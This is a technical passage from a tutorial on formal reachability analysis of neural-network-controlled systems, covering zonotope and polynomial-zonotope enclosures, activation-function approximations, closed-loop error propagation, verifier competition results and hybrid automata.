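An enclosure of a nonlinear plant can grow beyond all limits even when every run of the plant converges. The plant x′ = −x − x³ is a simple case, as all its runs go to zero. Suppose the current set is an interval of radius ρ around zero and the time steps are very short. The linear part, −x, shrinks the radius at the rate ρ. The second derivative is −6x, which is at most 6ρ in size, so the remainder bound is ½ · 6ρ · ρ² = 3ρ³. As an extra input, this error widens the interval at the rate 3ρ³. The radius of the enclosure therefore follows

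ρ′ = −ρ + 3ρ³.

The enclosure shrinks only if its radius is below 0.577. At a larger radius, the error adds more to the enclosure than the plant removes, and the error increases further as the enclosure grows. An enclosure that starts from [−0.6, 0.6] becomes infinite after 1.3 time units, although the true reachable set has by then shrunk to about [−0.14, 0.14]. An enclosure that starts from [−0.5, 0.5] converges to zero, as the plant does.

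Splitting [−0.6, 0.6] at zero prevents the blow-up. Each half has radius 0.3, and with the expansion point at its centre, the linear part shrinks the radius at a rate of 0.38 while the error grows it at a rate of only 0.16. Keeping second-order terms instead of splitting also works. The quadratic term is zero at the expansion point, but the third-order remainder is only ρ³, so the equation becomes ρ′ = −ρ + ρ³ and the critical radius rises from 0.577 to 1. Beyond 1 the enclosure still blows up, even though the plant is stable.

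If the linear part contracts at a rate a and the second derivative is at most M in size, the linearization error offsets the contraction at a critical radius of 2a/M, so doubling M halves this radius. If the linear part does not contract, no radius is small enough to keep the enclosure from growing. This is normally the case for an inverted pendulum within a control period, because the input stays fixed and nothing pushes the pendulum back. Its enclosure grows until the next control update, and it can shrink again only if the analysis keeps the dependency between the state and the network's response.

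Experiments on the Van der Pol oscillator fit this account. The oscillator has two states, and its runs approach a closed orbit. One can prove the orbit stable by following a set around it once and showing that the set returns inside itself. In 2008, linearization with zonotopes did this in 76 seconds by splitting the set. Without splitting, and starting from a rectangle of 0.30 by 0.04, Althoff's polynomial zonotopes completed the cycle in 23.2 seconds, while ordinary zonotopes with the same number of generators grew without bound. Kochdumper and Althoff then used a rectangle of 0.34 by 0.12, more than three times the area. Only the sparse format proved stability from this rectangle without splitting, in 16.5 seconds. The degree-2 format of 2013 took 13.4 seconds and zonotopes took 9.3, but neither proved stability.

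Sparse polynomial zonotopes have a critical size too, and Althoff and colleagues warn that linearization may be unable to proceed on highly nonlinear plants, such as chaotic ones. Chebyshev expansions, which fit a polynomial to the whole interval instead of to one point, can reduce the error further ("What to do when the result is unknown"). Taylor-model integrators build a polynomial for the solution itself instead of linearizing the plant ("Other tools and set representations for the same task").

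## Enclosing the output of the neural network

To compute the plant's motion over a control period, we need both the set of states and the set of control inputs. The set of control inputs is the image of the current state set under the network, meaning all outputs the network computes for those states.

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant bias, and applies an activation function μ. Three activation functions are common in controllers: ReLU, which is max(0, x); the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1; and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. The output layer often has no activation function. Weighted sums are linear maps, so zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes can represent their results exactly. Only the activation functions cause errors, and they are much easier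 to approximate than a plant with several states because each depends on a single variable.

### Why not compute the exact image

For a ReLU network, the exact image is a union of convex sets, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs, as in the exact method of Zhang and Xu. A network with v neurons has 2^v possible combinations, which Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) give as the worst-case number of convex sets in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. For 300 neurons, this is about 10^90.

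Small networks stay far below this limit. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the input plane, and v lines cut the plane into at most 1 + v + v(v − 1)/2 pieces. For 50 neurons, that is at most 1,276 pieces instead of 10^15. The number grows quickly with more inputs and layers. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early methods for closed loops merged pieces into convex hulls or boxes to limit their number, which often made the enclosure much too large.

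Sigmoid and tanh networks don't offer this option. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the graph of the sigmoid over an interval, so the graph has to be enclosed. Polynomial equations and inequalities can describe every polynomial zonotope, but not the sigmoid's graph, because the sigmoid contains an exponential function.

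### The layer-by-layer algorithm

Kochdumper and colleagues compute this enclosure with polynomial zonotopes, the sets whose generators can share factors. They go through the network one layer at a time and do the following for each neuron:

1. Multiply the current set by the neuron's weights and add the bias. The result is a one-dimensional set that contains every input the neuron can receive.
2. Find an interval [l, u] that contains this set.
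3. Choose a line or a quadratic g that is close to μ on [l, u].
4. Apply g to the set from item 1.
5. Bound the difference μ − g on [l, u] from below and above.

The results of item 4 for all neurons form the layer's output set. Adding the error intervals from item 5, each as a new independent generator, makes this set an enclosure, which is then the input to the next layer. Because all neurons in a layer share the same α factors, the set preserves dependencies between their outputs.

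A ReLU neuron needs to be approximated only if its input interval contains zero in its interior. Otherwise it is linear on the interval and adds no error.

The interval in item 2 is only an enclosure, because its exact ends would be the minimum and maximum of a polynomial, which take too long to compute for every neuron. Kochdumper and colleagues instead bound each term separately. A product of factors whose exponents are all even lies between 0 and 1, and any other product lies between −1 and 1. For 0.5α + 0.25α² this gives [−0.5, 0.75], although the true range is [−0.25, 0.75]. With a wider interval, g has to fit μ over a longer stretch, which increases the error and in turn widens the intervals of the next layer.

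### Replacing ReLU with a line

Zonotopes came to neural networks from hybrid-system verification. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced them to that field in 2005, and Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018. The linear formulas that Kochdumper and colleagues use come from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, in which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced the verifier DeepZ.

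Suppose l < 0 < u. The straight line between the two ends of the ReLU graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u), has slope λ = u/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line. The gap is largest at the kink, x = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). This number is positive because l is negative. Lowering the line by half the gap centres the error:

g(x) = λx − ul/(2(u − l)), with an error between ul/(2(u − l)) and −ul/(2(u − l)).

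On [−1, 1] the line is 0.5x + 0.25 and the error lies in [−0.25, 0.25].

Kochdumper and colleagues appear to have printed the two error bounds in the wrong order, with the positive number as the lower bound. Their linear formula for sigmoid and tanh has the same mistake. The swap does no harm when they add the error, because the error becomes a generator equal to half the difference between the bounds, and a generator and its negative describe the same set. But someone who copies the formulas into code that checks intervals will get an error message.

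### Replacing ReLU with a quadratic

A quadratic can follow the bend. Kochdumper and colleagues derive a closed form for ReLU by requiring that g has value 0 and slope 0 at l, and value u at u. These three conditions determine

g(x) = u (x − l)² / (u − l)².

On [−1, 1] this quadratic is g(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. To bound the error, we split the interval at zero, where ReLU changes slope. ReLU minus g is −0.25(x + 1)² on the left half and −0.25(x − 1)² on the right half. Both expressions are zero at the outer end and −0.25 at x = 0, so the error lies in [−0.25, 0], which is half as wide as the line's error interval. The same procedure works for any quadratic because the difference on each side of zero is also quadratic, so its extremes lie at the ends of the piece or where its derivative is zero.

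The closed-form quadratic works best when the interval is nearly symmetric about zero. On [−0.1, 1], its error ranges from −0.008 to 0.203, while the line's error is 0.091 wide, so the line is more than twice as accurate. On [−1, 0.1], the quadratic is again more accurate, but only slightly, with an error 0.083 wide compared with 0.091 for the line.

The alternative, polynomial regression, takes N evenly spaced samples of the activation function on [l, u] and chooses the three coefficients that minimise the average squared difference. Kochdumper and colleagues use ten samples. For ReLU on [−1, 1], with samples at both ends, this gives about 0.426x² + 0.5x + 0.104, with an error between −0.104 and 0.043. This error range is narrower than the closed form's, but in their experiments the closed form usually gave the tighter enclosure of the whole image for ReLU networks. They also suggest running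 several fits in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error. This is a sensible heuristic, but the error of one neuron on one interval only weakly indicates which fit is better for a network.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The linear abstraction for these functions uses the smaller of the two slopes at the ends of the interval, λ = min(μ′(l), μ′(u)). Sigmoid and tanh are steepest at zero and flatten on both sides, so their slope is at least λ everywhere on [l, u]. Hence μ(x) − λx never decreases, and it lies between μ(l) − λl and μ(u) − λu. The midpoint of these two values is the line's constant term. The error is at most half their difference:

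½ (μ(u) − μ(l) − λ(u − l)), in either direction.

*From Points to Sets* (2026) instead uses the slope of the chord between the endpoints of the tanh graph and calculates the error interval for that slope.

There are two ways to fit a quadratic. Regression works as for ReLU. A Taylor expansion takes the value, slope and second derivative of μ at the midpoint of the interval, an approach also used by Verisig 2.0, a tool based on Taylor models. For tanh on [0, 2], the four replacements have the following errors:

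| Replacement for tanh on [0, 2] | Lowest error | Highest error | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with the smaller end slope | −0.411 | 0.411 | 0.823 |
| Line with the chord slope | −0.141 | 0.141 | 0.283 |
| Quadratic from a Taylor expansion at 1 | −0.025 | 0.102 | 0.127 |
| Quadratic from regression with ten samples | −0.016 | 0.018 | 0.034 |

The Taylor quadratic is very accurate near the midpoint of the interval but loses accuracy towards the ends, whereas regression spreads the error over the interval. This agrees with Kochdumper and colleagues' finding that regression usually performs better for sigmoid and tanh.

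The line with the smaller end slope gives the exact output range, from tanh(0) = 0 to tanh(2) = 0.964, even though it compares poorly in this table. The chord line allows outputs up to 1.247, which tanh never reaches. But the line with the smaller end slope has a slope of only 0.07, so it loses almost all of the dependency between the neuron's input and output. Which line is better depends on whether the range or the dependency matters more for the later layers.

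Bounding the error of a quadratic takes more work for sigmoid and tanh than for ReLU, because the difference μ − g has no simple formula for its extremes. Kochdumper and colleagues sample the difference on a fine grid and use its derivative to cover the gaps. The slope of the sigmoid lies between 0 and 0.25 and that of tanh between 0 and 1. The slope of g is linear, so it takes its extreme values at l and u. These ranges give a maximum rate r at which the difference can change. If the samples are at most δ/r apart, the difference cannot change by more than δ between neighbouring samples. Adding δ to the largest sample and subtracting it from the smallest gives proven bounds. With δ = 0.001, the value they chose, the regression quadratic in the table needs about 2,200 samples for this one neuron.

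Kochdumper and colleagues use only quadratics for simplicity and call the extension to higher degrees straightforward. With Taylor expansions, however, a higher degree can increase the error. Xie and Alanwar explain that a Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. The nearest such points are at a distance of π from zero for the sigmoid and π/2, about 1.57, for tanh. When tanh is expanded around zero, the error on the interval [−2, 2] therefore eventually grows with every added degree. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials instead, which are covered in "What to do when the result is unknown".

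### What a curved set adds

A small network shows what the quadratic achieves. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two, which gives |x|.

We start with x = α. When we approximate the activation functions with lines, the hidden neurons become 0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25β₁ and −0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25β₂, where β₁ and β₂ represent the approximation errors. The two neurons add up to 0.5 + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂, which gives the correct output range, [0, 1]. But α has cancelled, so the enclosure includes every output between 0 and 1 at every x.

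With quadratic approximations, the hidden neurons become 0.25α² + 0.5α + 0.25 and 0.25α² − 0.5α + 0.25, each with an error in [−0.25, 0]. Their sum is 0.5α² + 0.5 with an error in [−0.5, 0], so the output lies in [0, 0.5] at x = 0 and in [0.5, 1] at x = ±1. The overall range is still [0, 1], but the set of possible input-output pairs has half the area, which matters when the network is a controller because the plant responds to these pairs.

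Zhang and Xu use the triangle relaxation with constrained zonotopes, and other methods use it with star sets, a closely related representation. In this example, it gives |x| ≤ output ≤ 1. This region has the same area as the quadratic enclosure and is exact at x = ±1, but at x = 0 it allows every output from 0 to 1. Any convex enclosure must allow these outputs, because a convex set that contains the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1).

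### Why deep layers usually get lines

Squaring a set multiplies its generators with one another, as it does for the plant. If the set has h dependent and q independent generators before the layer, squaring adds h(h + 1)/2 dependent generators. It also adds hq independent generators from mixed products and q(q + 1)/2 from products of independent generators. Each neuron with a nonzero approximation error then adds one more independent generator.

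The ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark, issue turn advisories that help aircraft avoid collisions. They have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. If all neurons need an approximation and nobody reduces the order, quadratics throughout would give these counts:

| After hidden layer | Dependent generators | Independent generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input box) | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
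| 2 | 230 | 2,375 |
| 3 | 26,795 | 3,370,175 |

Merging terms with equal exponents reduces the 230 dependent generators to 125, but this hardly helps with the independent ones.

A linear approximation only rescales the existing generators. Each approximated ReLU neuron then adds one generator for its error, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes for ordinary zonotopes. With linear approximations in all six layers, an ACAS Xu network would end with at most 305 generators. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest linear approximation as an alternative to the order reduction they recommend after each layer of a deep network. On ACAS Xu, they use quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the other four.

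Quadratics probably also help more in the early layers. The input box has only dependent generators, so its square is exact. After two layers, most generators are independent, and nearly all the computation for a third quadratic would go to products that lose their dependency anyway. Kochdumper and colleagues chose the layers by hand and left automating the choice to future work ("What to do when the result is unknown").

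### How tight the enclosures are

Kochdumper and colleagues compared image enclosures on randomly generated networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, using [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] as the input set. They plotted the results for one network per activation function (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh). Zonotopes with the linear abstraction work for all three functions. Star sets with the triangle relaxation work only for ReLU, and the Taylor models they tested work only for sigmoid and tanh.

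In all three drawings, the polynomial zonotope follows the exact image most closely. The image is not convex, but zonotopes and star sets produce convex enclosures. Taylor models capture some of the non-convexity but are less precise than polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute this partly to how errors are stored, since a Taylor model collects them in an interval that grows rapidly, whereas a polynomial zonotope collects them in a zonotope. They also note that regression usually fits the activation function better than a Taylor expansion does.

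Both reasons are plausible, and the tanh example above supports the second. But the comparison is weak evidence because it only shows pictures of three random networks, without areas or computing times. The single hidden layer also favours polynomial zonotopes, because its errors pass only through the linear output layer and never enter another quadratic. The test therefore leaves out the growth in generators and the loss of dependency that come with depth.

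### Results on open-loop benchmarks

Open-loop verification checks only whether the network's outputs satisfy a condition for all inputs in a given set. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a plant. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes CORA's support for both.

For the open-loop case, Kochdumper and colleagues tested polynomial zonotopes on five of the 186 combinations of network and requirement in the ACAS Xu benchmark, using the machine used for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). They split the input set recursively until each piece gave a definite result, which took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds per combination. Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest of 14 methods on one combination, at 0.31 seconds, but the verifier nnenum was faster on the other four, at 0.05 to 0.08 seconds. On these five combinations, at least,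 the method is comparable in speed to specialised tools for networks of this size.

CORA competes in VNN-COMP with ordinary zonotopes rather than polynomial ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CORA propagates many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor, splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could violate the requirement. A tool gets 10 points for each correct result, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then scale each benchmark's points so that the best tool gets 100.

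CORA came fourth of seven in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it sixth of thirteen a year later. The figures below are for the competition's main track.

| CORA in VNN-COMP | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 4 of 7 | 6 of 13 |
| Score (winner's score) | 987.2 (1,566.9) | 1,055.5 (2,344.0) |
| Instances solved (winner's) | 1,872 (2,575) | 1,776 (3,164) |
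| Requirements proved | 926 | 878 |
| Counterexamples found | 946 | 898 |
| Incorrect results | 2 | 1 |
| Benchmarks entered | 14 of 16 | 13 of 24 |

CORA placed lower in 2026 even though its average score per benchmark entered rose from about 71 to 81 points. The list of benchmarks was longer, and CORA skipped nearly half of them, scoring nothing on those. It also faced more competitors. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with splitting on graphics processors, won both times ("Other tools and set representations for the same task"). Zonotopes by themselves don't keep CORA from ranking higher, since PyRAT, a verifier that also relies on them, came third in both years.

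These rankings are weak evidence of how well the tools handle controllers. Most of the benchmarks concern image classifiers and other networks with far more inputs than a typical plant has states, and a tool can split heavily because each instance requires only one pass through the network. The benchmark closest to a control loop is cersyve, whose networks have two to six inputs and combine the plant, the controller and a safety certificate. In 2026 it accounted for 12 of the track's 3,373 instances.

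## Joining plant and controller over many control periods

The network algorithm computes a set of inputs from a set of states, and the plant algorithm computes a set of later states from a set of states and inputs. To analyse the closed loop, we run one after the other in each control period, often for dozens of periods. Neither algorithm changes much. The main difficulty is passing sets between them while keeping track of which inputs belong to which states.

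### The closed-loop algorithm

Kochdumper and colleagues start with the set of initial states and do the following in each control period:

1. Enclose the network's outputs for the current set of states.
2. Pair states with inputs, which gives a set of longer vectors (x, u).
3. Treat the input as an additional state that never changes. The plant becomes the extended system x′ = f(x, u, w), u′ = 0, where w is a bounded disturbance.
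4. Enclose the motion of the extended system, starting from the paired set. This gives one set for the end of the control period and one for the whole period.
5. Project both sets back to the original states by deleting the input coordinates.
6. Use the end set as the current set for the next period.

The whole-period sets together contain every state the system can reach up to the final time, so these are the sets to check against obstacles. The proof is by induction. If the current set contains all reachable states, so does the next one, because each approximation comes with an error set that covers the difference. Xie and Alanwar give this proof for discrete-time loops.

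Item 3 is needed even though the plant algorithm already accepts uncertain inputs, because an uncertain input may change at any moment, while the actuators hold the control input for the whole period. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives an example in which two time steps share one held input u, with x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x(2) = x(0), so if x(0) lies in [−1, 1], so does x(2). If the analysis lets u take a new value from [−1, 1] at each step, the range for x(2) grows to [−3, 3]. Disturbances can change within a period, so they remain uncertain inputs.

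The network's inputs often differ from the plant's raw state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive cruise control benchmark whose plant has six states: the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. These are affine functions of the state, so zonotopes represent the conversion exactly. The algorithm assumes that the network computes its output instantly.

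### Ten periods with and without the dependency

The scalar example used for linear plants also shows what the pairing does in this algorithm. The plant is now x′ = u with a control period of 1, so the state changes from x to x + u. The controller is exactly u = −0.5x, and x starts in [−1, 1], written as x = α.

The paired set is the line segment of points (α, −0.5α). The extended system maps (x, u) to (x + u, u), so the segment becomes (0.5α, −0.5α), and projecting onto x gives 0.5α. The set's radius halves every period and is about 0.001 after ten periods.

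If the handover passes on only the range of the states, [−1, 1], and the range of the inputs, [−0.5, 0.5], the paired set is a box with the points (α, 0.5β). The radius then grows by a factor of 1.5 in every period. After ten periods it is about 58, which is 59,049 times the true radius.

Both ranges were exact in the first period, and neither the plant nor the network needed an approximation, so a better network verifier would not help.

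### What each interface keeps

A controller with a kink shows the differences between the existing interfaces more clearly than a linear one. With the same plant and initial set and u = −max(0, x), positive states go to zero and negative states stay where they are, so the exact next set is [−1, 0].

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a MATLAB tool with two handovers. For linear plants, it uses star sets for both network and plant. A star set is a centre plus vectors scaled by variables that must satisfy linear constraints. State and input use the same variables, which preserves the link between them. With the triangle relaxation of the ReLU, this gives exactly [−1, 0] in the example.

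For nonlinear plants, NNV computes the network's outputs with star sets and passes them to CORA, which encloses the plant's motion with zonotopes. Each tool keeps the dependencies inside its own computation, but passing sets between the tools loses the link between state and input. In the example, this gives [−2, 1] even if the input range is exact. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) shows the effect over many periods on a unicycle model with four states and two inputs. NNV's enclosure widened quickly, and in the 2021 competition the tool ran out of memory before the end.

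The Julia toolbox JuliaReach encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials in variables between −1 and 1 plus an interval for the error. It encloses the network's output with zonotopes. Schilling and colleagues designed an interface that connects the two through structured zonotopes, which have two generators per dimension. Half of the generators can point in any direction, and the rest lie along the axes.

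Suppose a Taylor model has the two coordinates

1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a² and 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b².

The linear terms become the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). The term 0.6a² ranges over [0, 0.6], so it moves the centre by 0.3 and adds the generator (0.3, 0). The term 0.6b² likewise adds (0, 0.3). The resulting structured zonotope has its centre at (2, 1.5), but the dependence of 0.6a² on a is lost. Converting a structured zonotope to a Taylor model loses nothing, because the axis-aligned generators fit exactly into the Taylor model's error interval. The network's output zonotope usually has more generators than this one, so it needs an order reduction before the conversion.

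Schilling and colleagues use the converted set only as input to the network, so conversion losses don't add up in the states over successive periods. They keep the Taylor model of the states and replace only its control-input part with the network's new outputs. This preserves dependencies among the states from one period to the next, including nonlinear ones. But the polynomial for the control inputs has its own variables, and Trapiello and colleagues point out that this breaks the link between the network's inputs and outputs. On the linear example above, the method as described would give the same growth factor of 1.5 as the box. It works better on real benchmarks because their initial sets are small and the runs fairly short.

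Polynomial zonotopes preserve the dependence between the state and the control input. The network algorithm builds its output set from the factors of the state set. The output generators that correspond to those of the state set come first, in the same order, and the new ones follow. Kochdumper and colleagues combine the two sets by stacking their generator matrices. Each original column then holds a generator of the state set and, below it, the input's response to the same factor, while the new columns have zeros in the state part. The general Cartesian product for polynomial zonotopes would instead give the two sets separate factors.

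In the example, the closed-form quadratic for the ReLU makes the next state −0.25(α − 1)² plus an error between 0 and 0.25, so the enclosure is [−1, 0.25]. The method also stacks independent generators, which preserves their linear effect on the input. It loses the dependencies between products that contain independent factors, and all dependencies in the terms that order reduction has replaced with a box.

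Trapiello and colleagues number the factors of their symbolic zonotopes, as Kochdumper and Althoff do for polynomial zonotopes. The factors keep their numbers through the network, the plant and the order reduction, so the method preserves all linear dependencies until a reduction removes a factor. It does not preserve nonlinear dependencies. When a line replaces the ReLU, the example gives [−1, 0.5].

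The method also covers nonlinear plants. One example is x⁺ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where x starts in [0, 1], written as x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁. The network's output is 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂, where s₂ stands for an approximation error, and the sine becomes 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄. The two s₁ terms partly cancel when the output is subtracted from the sine, so the next state has radius 0.45. The radius would be 0.85 if the sine and the network's output did not share s₁. A second version, symbolic polynotopes, also allows products and powers of the factors, much like polynomial zonotopes.

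Two benchmarks allow a rough comparison. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons and acts every 0.2 seconds for 10 seconds. The controller for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm as its actuator, acts once per second for 20 seconds.

| Interface | Unicycle (s) | TORA (s) | Plant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured zonotopes | 93 | 2,040 | continuous |
| Polynomial zonotopes | 3 | 13 | continuous |
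| Symbolic zonotopes | 21.4 | 1.5 | Euler steps of 0.001 s |

Most of JuliaReach's run time came from splitting the initial set. Without splitting, the unicycle's final set fit within the goal in three of four coordinates but narrowly failed to fit in the fourth, so Schilling and colleagues divided the initial set into 24 pieces. TORA needed even more splitting. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to coarse zonotope bounds on the network, while Kochdumper and colleagues attribute it to the dependencies lost when JuliaReach encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. We cannot tell from the table which explanation is right, because the methods also differ in how they approximate the network and the plant. The methods also ran on different computers, but hardware cannot explain a 150-fold difference in run time.

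Symbolic zonotopes are fast, but Trapiello and colleagues replace the differential equation with Euler steps and do not bound the resulting error. On TORA, the result depends on the step size. With one-second steps, the discretised system is unstable, and the analysis finds a definite violation after three seconds. With steps of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds, the analysis proves the requirement.

More recent tools also keep state and input in a shared form. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach symbolically combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the network's output is a Taylor model with a linear polynomial.

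### How errors travel around the loop

Even with a perfect handover between plant and controller, every control period adds errors from enclosing the plant, enclosing the network and reducing the zonotope order. The next period starts from the enlarged set, so the enclosure of the network must cover states that no run reaches, which adds control inputs that no run uses.

Suppose the closed loop multiplies the radius of a set by λ in each period and the approximations add a fixed error e. The radius approaches e/(1 − λ) if λ is below 1 and grows without bound otherwise. The limit is 2e for λ = 0.5 and 20e for λ = 0.95, so a loop that corrects deviations slowly is much harder to verify than one that corrects them fast.

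In practice e depends on the size of the set. The plant's linearization error grows with the square of the set's radius, so it quickly becomes negligible as the set shrinks. But the error of a ReLU neuron whose input range is symmetric about zero grows in proportion to the radius, so it stays the same fraction of the radius however small the set becomes.

This can ruin a proof for a very simple loop. Take the plant x⁺ = x + u again, now with u = −1.5x, so that every run changes sign and halves in each period. A ReLU network can compute this controller exactly with two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose output weights are −1.5 and 1.5. On the interval [−ρ, ρ], replacing each neuron by a line causes an error of up to ρ/4, and the weights turn the two errors into 0.75ρ. The next radius is

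0.5ρ + 0.75ρ = 1.25ρ.

The enclosure grows by a quarter in each period, even though the interface keeps the dependency between state and input. Starting from a smaller interval around zero does not prevent this growth.

Quadratic approximations make the radius shrink. With the closed-form quadratic, the curved terms of the two neurons cancel, the remaining error is 0.375ρ, and the radius is multiplied by 0.875. Trapiello and colleagues use another quadratic, whose error on this interval is only ρ/16 in either direction, and this lowers the factor to 0.69. The curved terms can cancel only if the interface can store them, so the choice of set representation affects network errors too.

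If the interface keeps the factors of old errors, a good controller reduces those errors in the enclosure along with real deviations. When the network's approximation error moves the state set in one period, the next control input responds to this deviation as it would to any other. Reach-LP, the linear-programming method for linear plants, uses the link between state and input within each step but breaks the dependencies between steps, as Trapiello and colleagues note.

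Order reduction limits how long the factors last. Trapiello and colleagues keep the factors with the largest effect on the current set and merge the rest into new independent ones. They allowed 200 factors in all their experiments. Kochdumper and colleagues consider the fast-growing error intervals of Taylor models the bottleneck in closed loops for two competing tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. Xie and Alanwar found a related limit with polynomial zonotopes. Once they raised the polynomial degree far enough, the box that stores the errors limited the method, rather than the dynamics.

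Since symbolic zonotopes number their factors, they show how much of an enclosure consists of accumulated error. At any time t the state set has the form

x(t) = c + R s + G e,

where s contains the factors of the initial set and e contains those added later by disturbances and approximations. If there are no disturbances and G is small compared with R, the set is large because the initial set was large. If G dominates, the enclosure is loose. On a double pendulum with initial ranges 0.3 wide in all four states, the accumulated error became so large within one second, or 20 control periods, that Trapiello and colleagues could neither prove the requirement nor find a definite violation without splitting.

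### Why frequent control updates can hurt

A controller that acts more often usually controls better, but its analysis has to pass sets between the plant and the network more often. Schilling and colleagues list the number of control periods as one of three main factors in how hard a problem is, along with the sizes of the plant and the network, because each period adds another conversion between set representations.

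Return to x′ = u and u = −0.5x, now with a control period of length h. The true set shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.5h in each period. Suppose that order reduction or conversion enlarges the set by 5 percent once per period. After 10 time units, starting from radius 1, the results are:

| Control period h | Number of periods | True radius | Radius of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
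| 0.1 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.006 | 109 |

With short periods, the controller shrinks the set only slightly before the next enlargement. At h = 0.05, the set truly shrinks by a factor of 0.975 per period, which is not enough to offset the enlargement factor of 1.05.

The set can grow even when the order is well chosen. If the plant oscillates, it rotates the set, and an interface based on boxes has to enclose the rotated set in a new box each period. The resulting growth is called the wrapping effect. With eight periods per rotation, a square becomes 16 times wider after one full rotation. With eighty, each box fits more closely, but the square becomes about 335 times wider.

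By contrast, an error e in the network's output, held as the plant's input, moves the state by only he per period in this example. Shorter periods therefore also mean smaller errors per period, and the limit is 2e for every h. If the plant is unstable, frequent updates can even tighten the enclosure, since the plant's motion spreads the set for less time before the controller responds. Whether frequent updates help or hurt thus depends on how much precision each handover loses. The CartPole result in "How accurate and how fast the tools are on shared benchmarks" bears on this.

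The control period is part of the system, so a user can't lengthen it to make the proof easier. The tool immrax, by Jafarpour and colleagues, has no handovers between plant and controller because it treats the network as acting continuously. Sasaki and colleagues note that it therefore analyzes every competition benchmark without the sample-and-hold. Such a proof applies to a different system from the sampled one. For example, the plant x′ = u with u = −2.5x converges under continuous feedback, but under sampled control with a period of 1, the state is multiplied by −1.5 in every period and diverges.

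## Systems and controllers that switch between modes

Each plant so far has followed a single differential equation. Many physical systems, called hybrid systems, switch between several, as when a gearbox shifts, a foot lands, or a thermostat turns the heating off. A controller can also switch, for instance when a network picks one of a few fixed commands instead of computing a continuous value. The analysis within one mode works as before, but switching adds a difficulty because the states in a set usually don't all change mode at the same time.

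### Hybrid automata

The usual model of such a system is a hybrid automaton. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, in *Manual v2026*, the current manual of CORA, define it as a list of modes, which they call locations. Each mode has

- a flow, which is the differential equation that applies in this mode;
- an invariant, which is the set of states where the flow is valid;
- a list of transitions, each with a guard (the states in which the transition can happen), a reset (a function that gives the state after the jump) and a target mode.

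A run may take a transition whenever its state is in the guard. It must take one if it would otherwise leave the invariant.

The manual's example is a bouncing ball, whose state is its height and vertical velocity. It has only one mode, in which gravity lowers the velocity by 9.81 m/s every second. The invariant is that the height is at least zero. The guard contains all states with zero height and a velocity of zero or less. The reset keeps the height and multiplies the velocity by −0.75, and the ball stays in the same mode. The manual's drawing gives the invariant as velocity ≥ 0, which would rule out falling, but the accompanying code has the correct condition, height ≥ 0.

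A guard can also be a whole region. *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) uses a thermostat model whose heating mode has the invariant that the temperature is at most 23 degrees and a guard that starts at 22. The heating may therefore turn off at any temperature between 22 and 23 degrees, and the analysis has to cover all of them.

A sampled controller fits the same definition. We add the held input u and a clock c to the state, with u′ = 0 and c′ = 1. The guard is c = h, where h is the control period, and the reset sets u to π(x) and c to 0. Every run reaches this guard at the same time, so it is easy to handle, unlike guards that depend on the plant's state.

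### Why guards are hard

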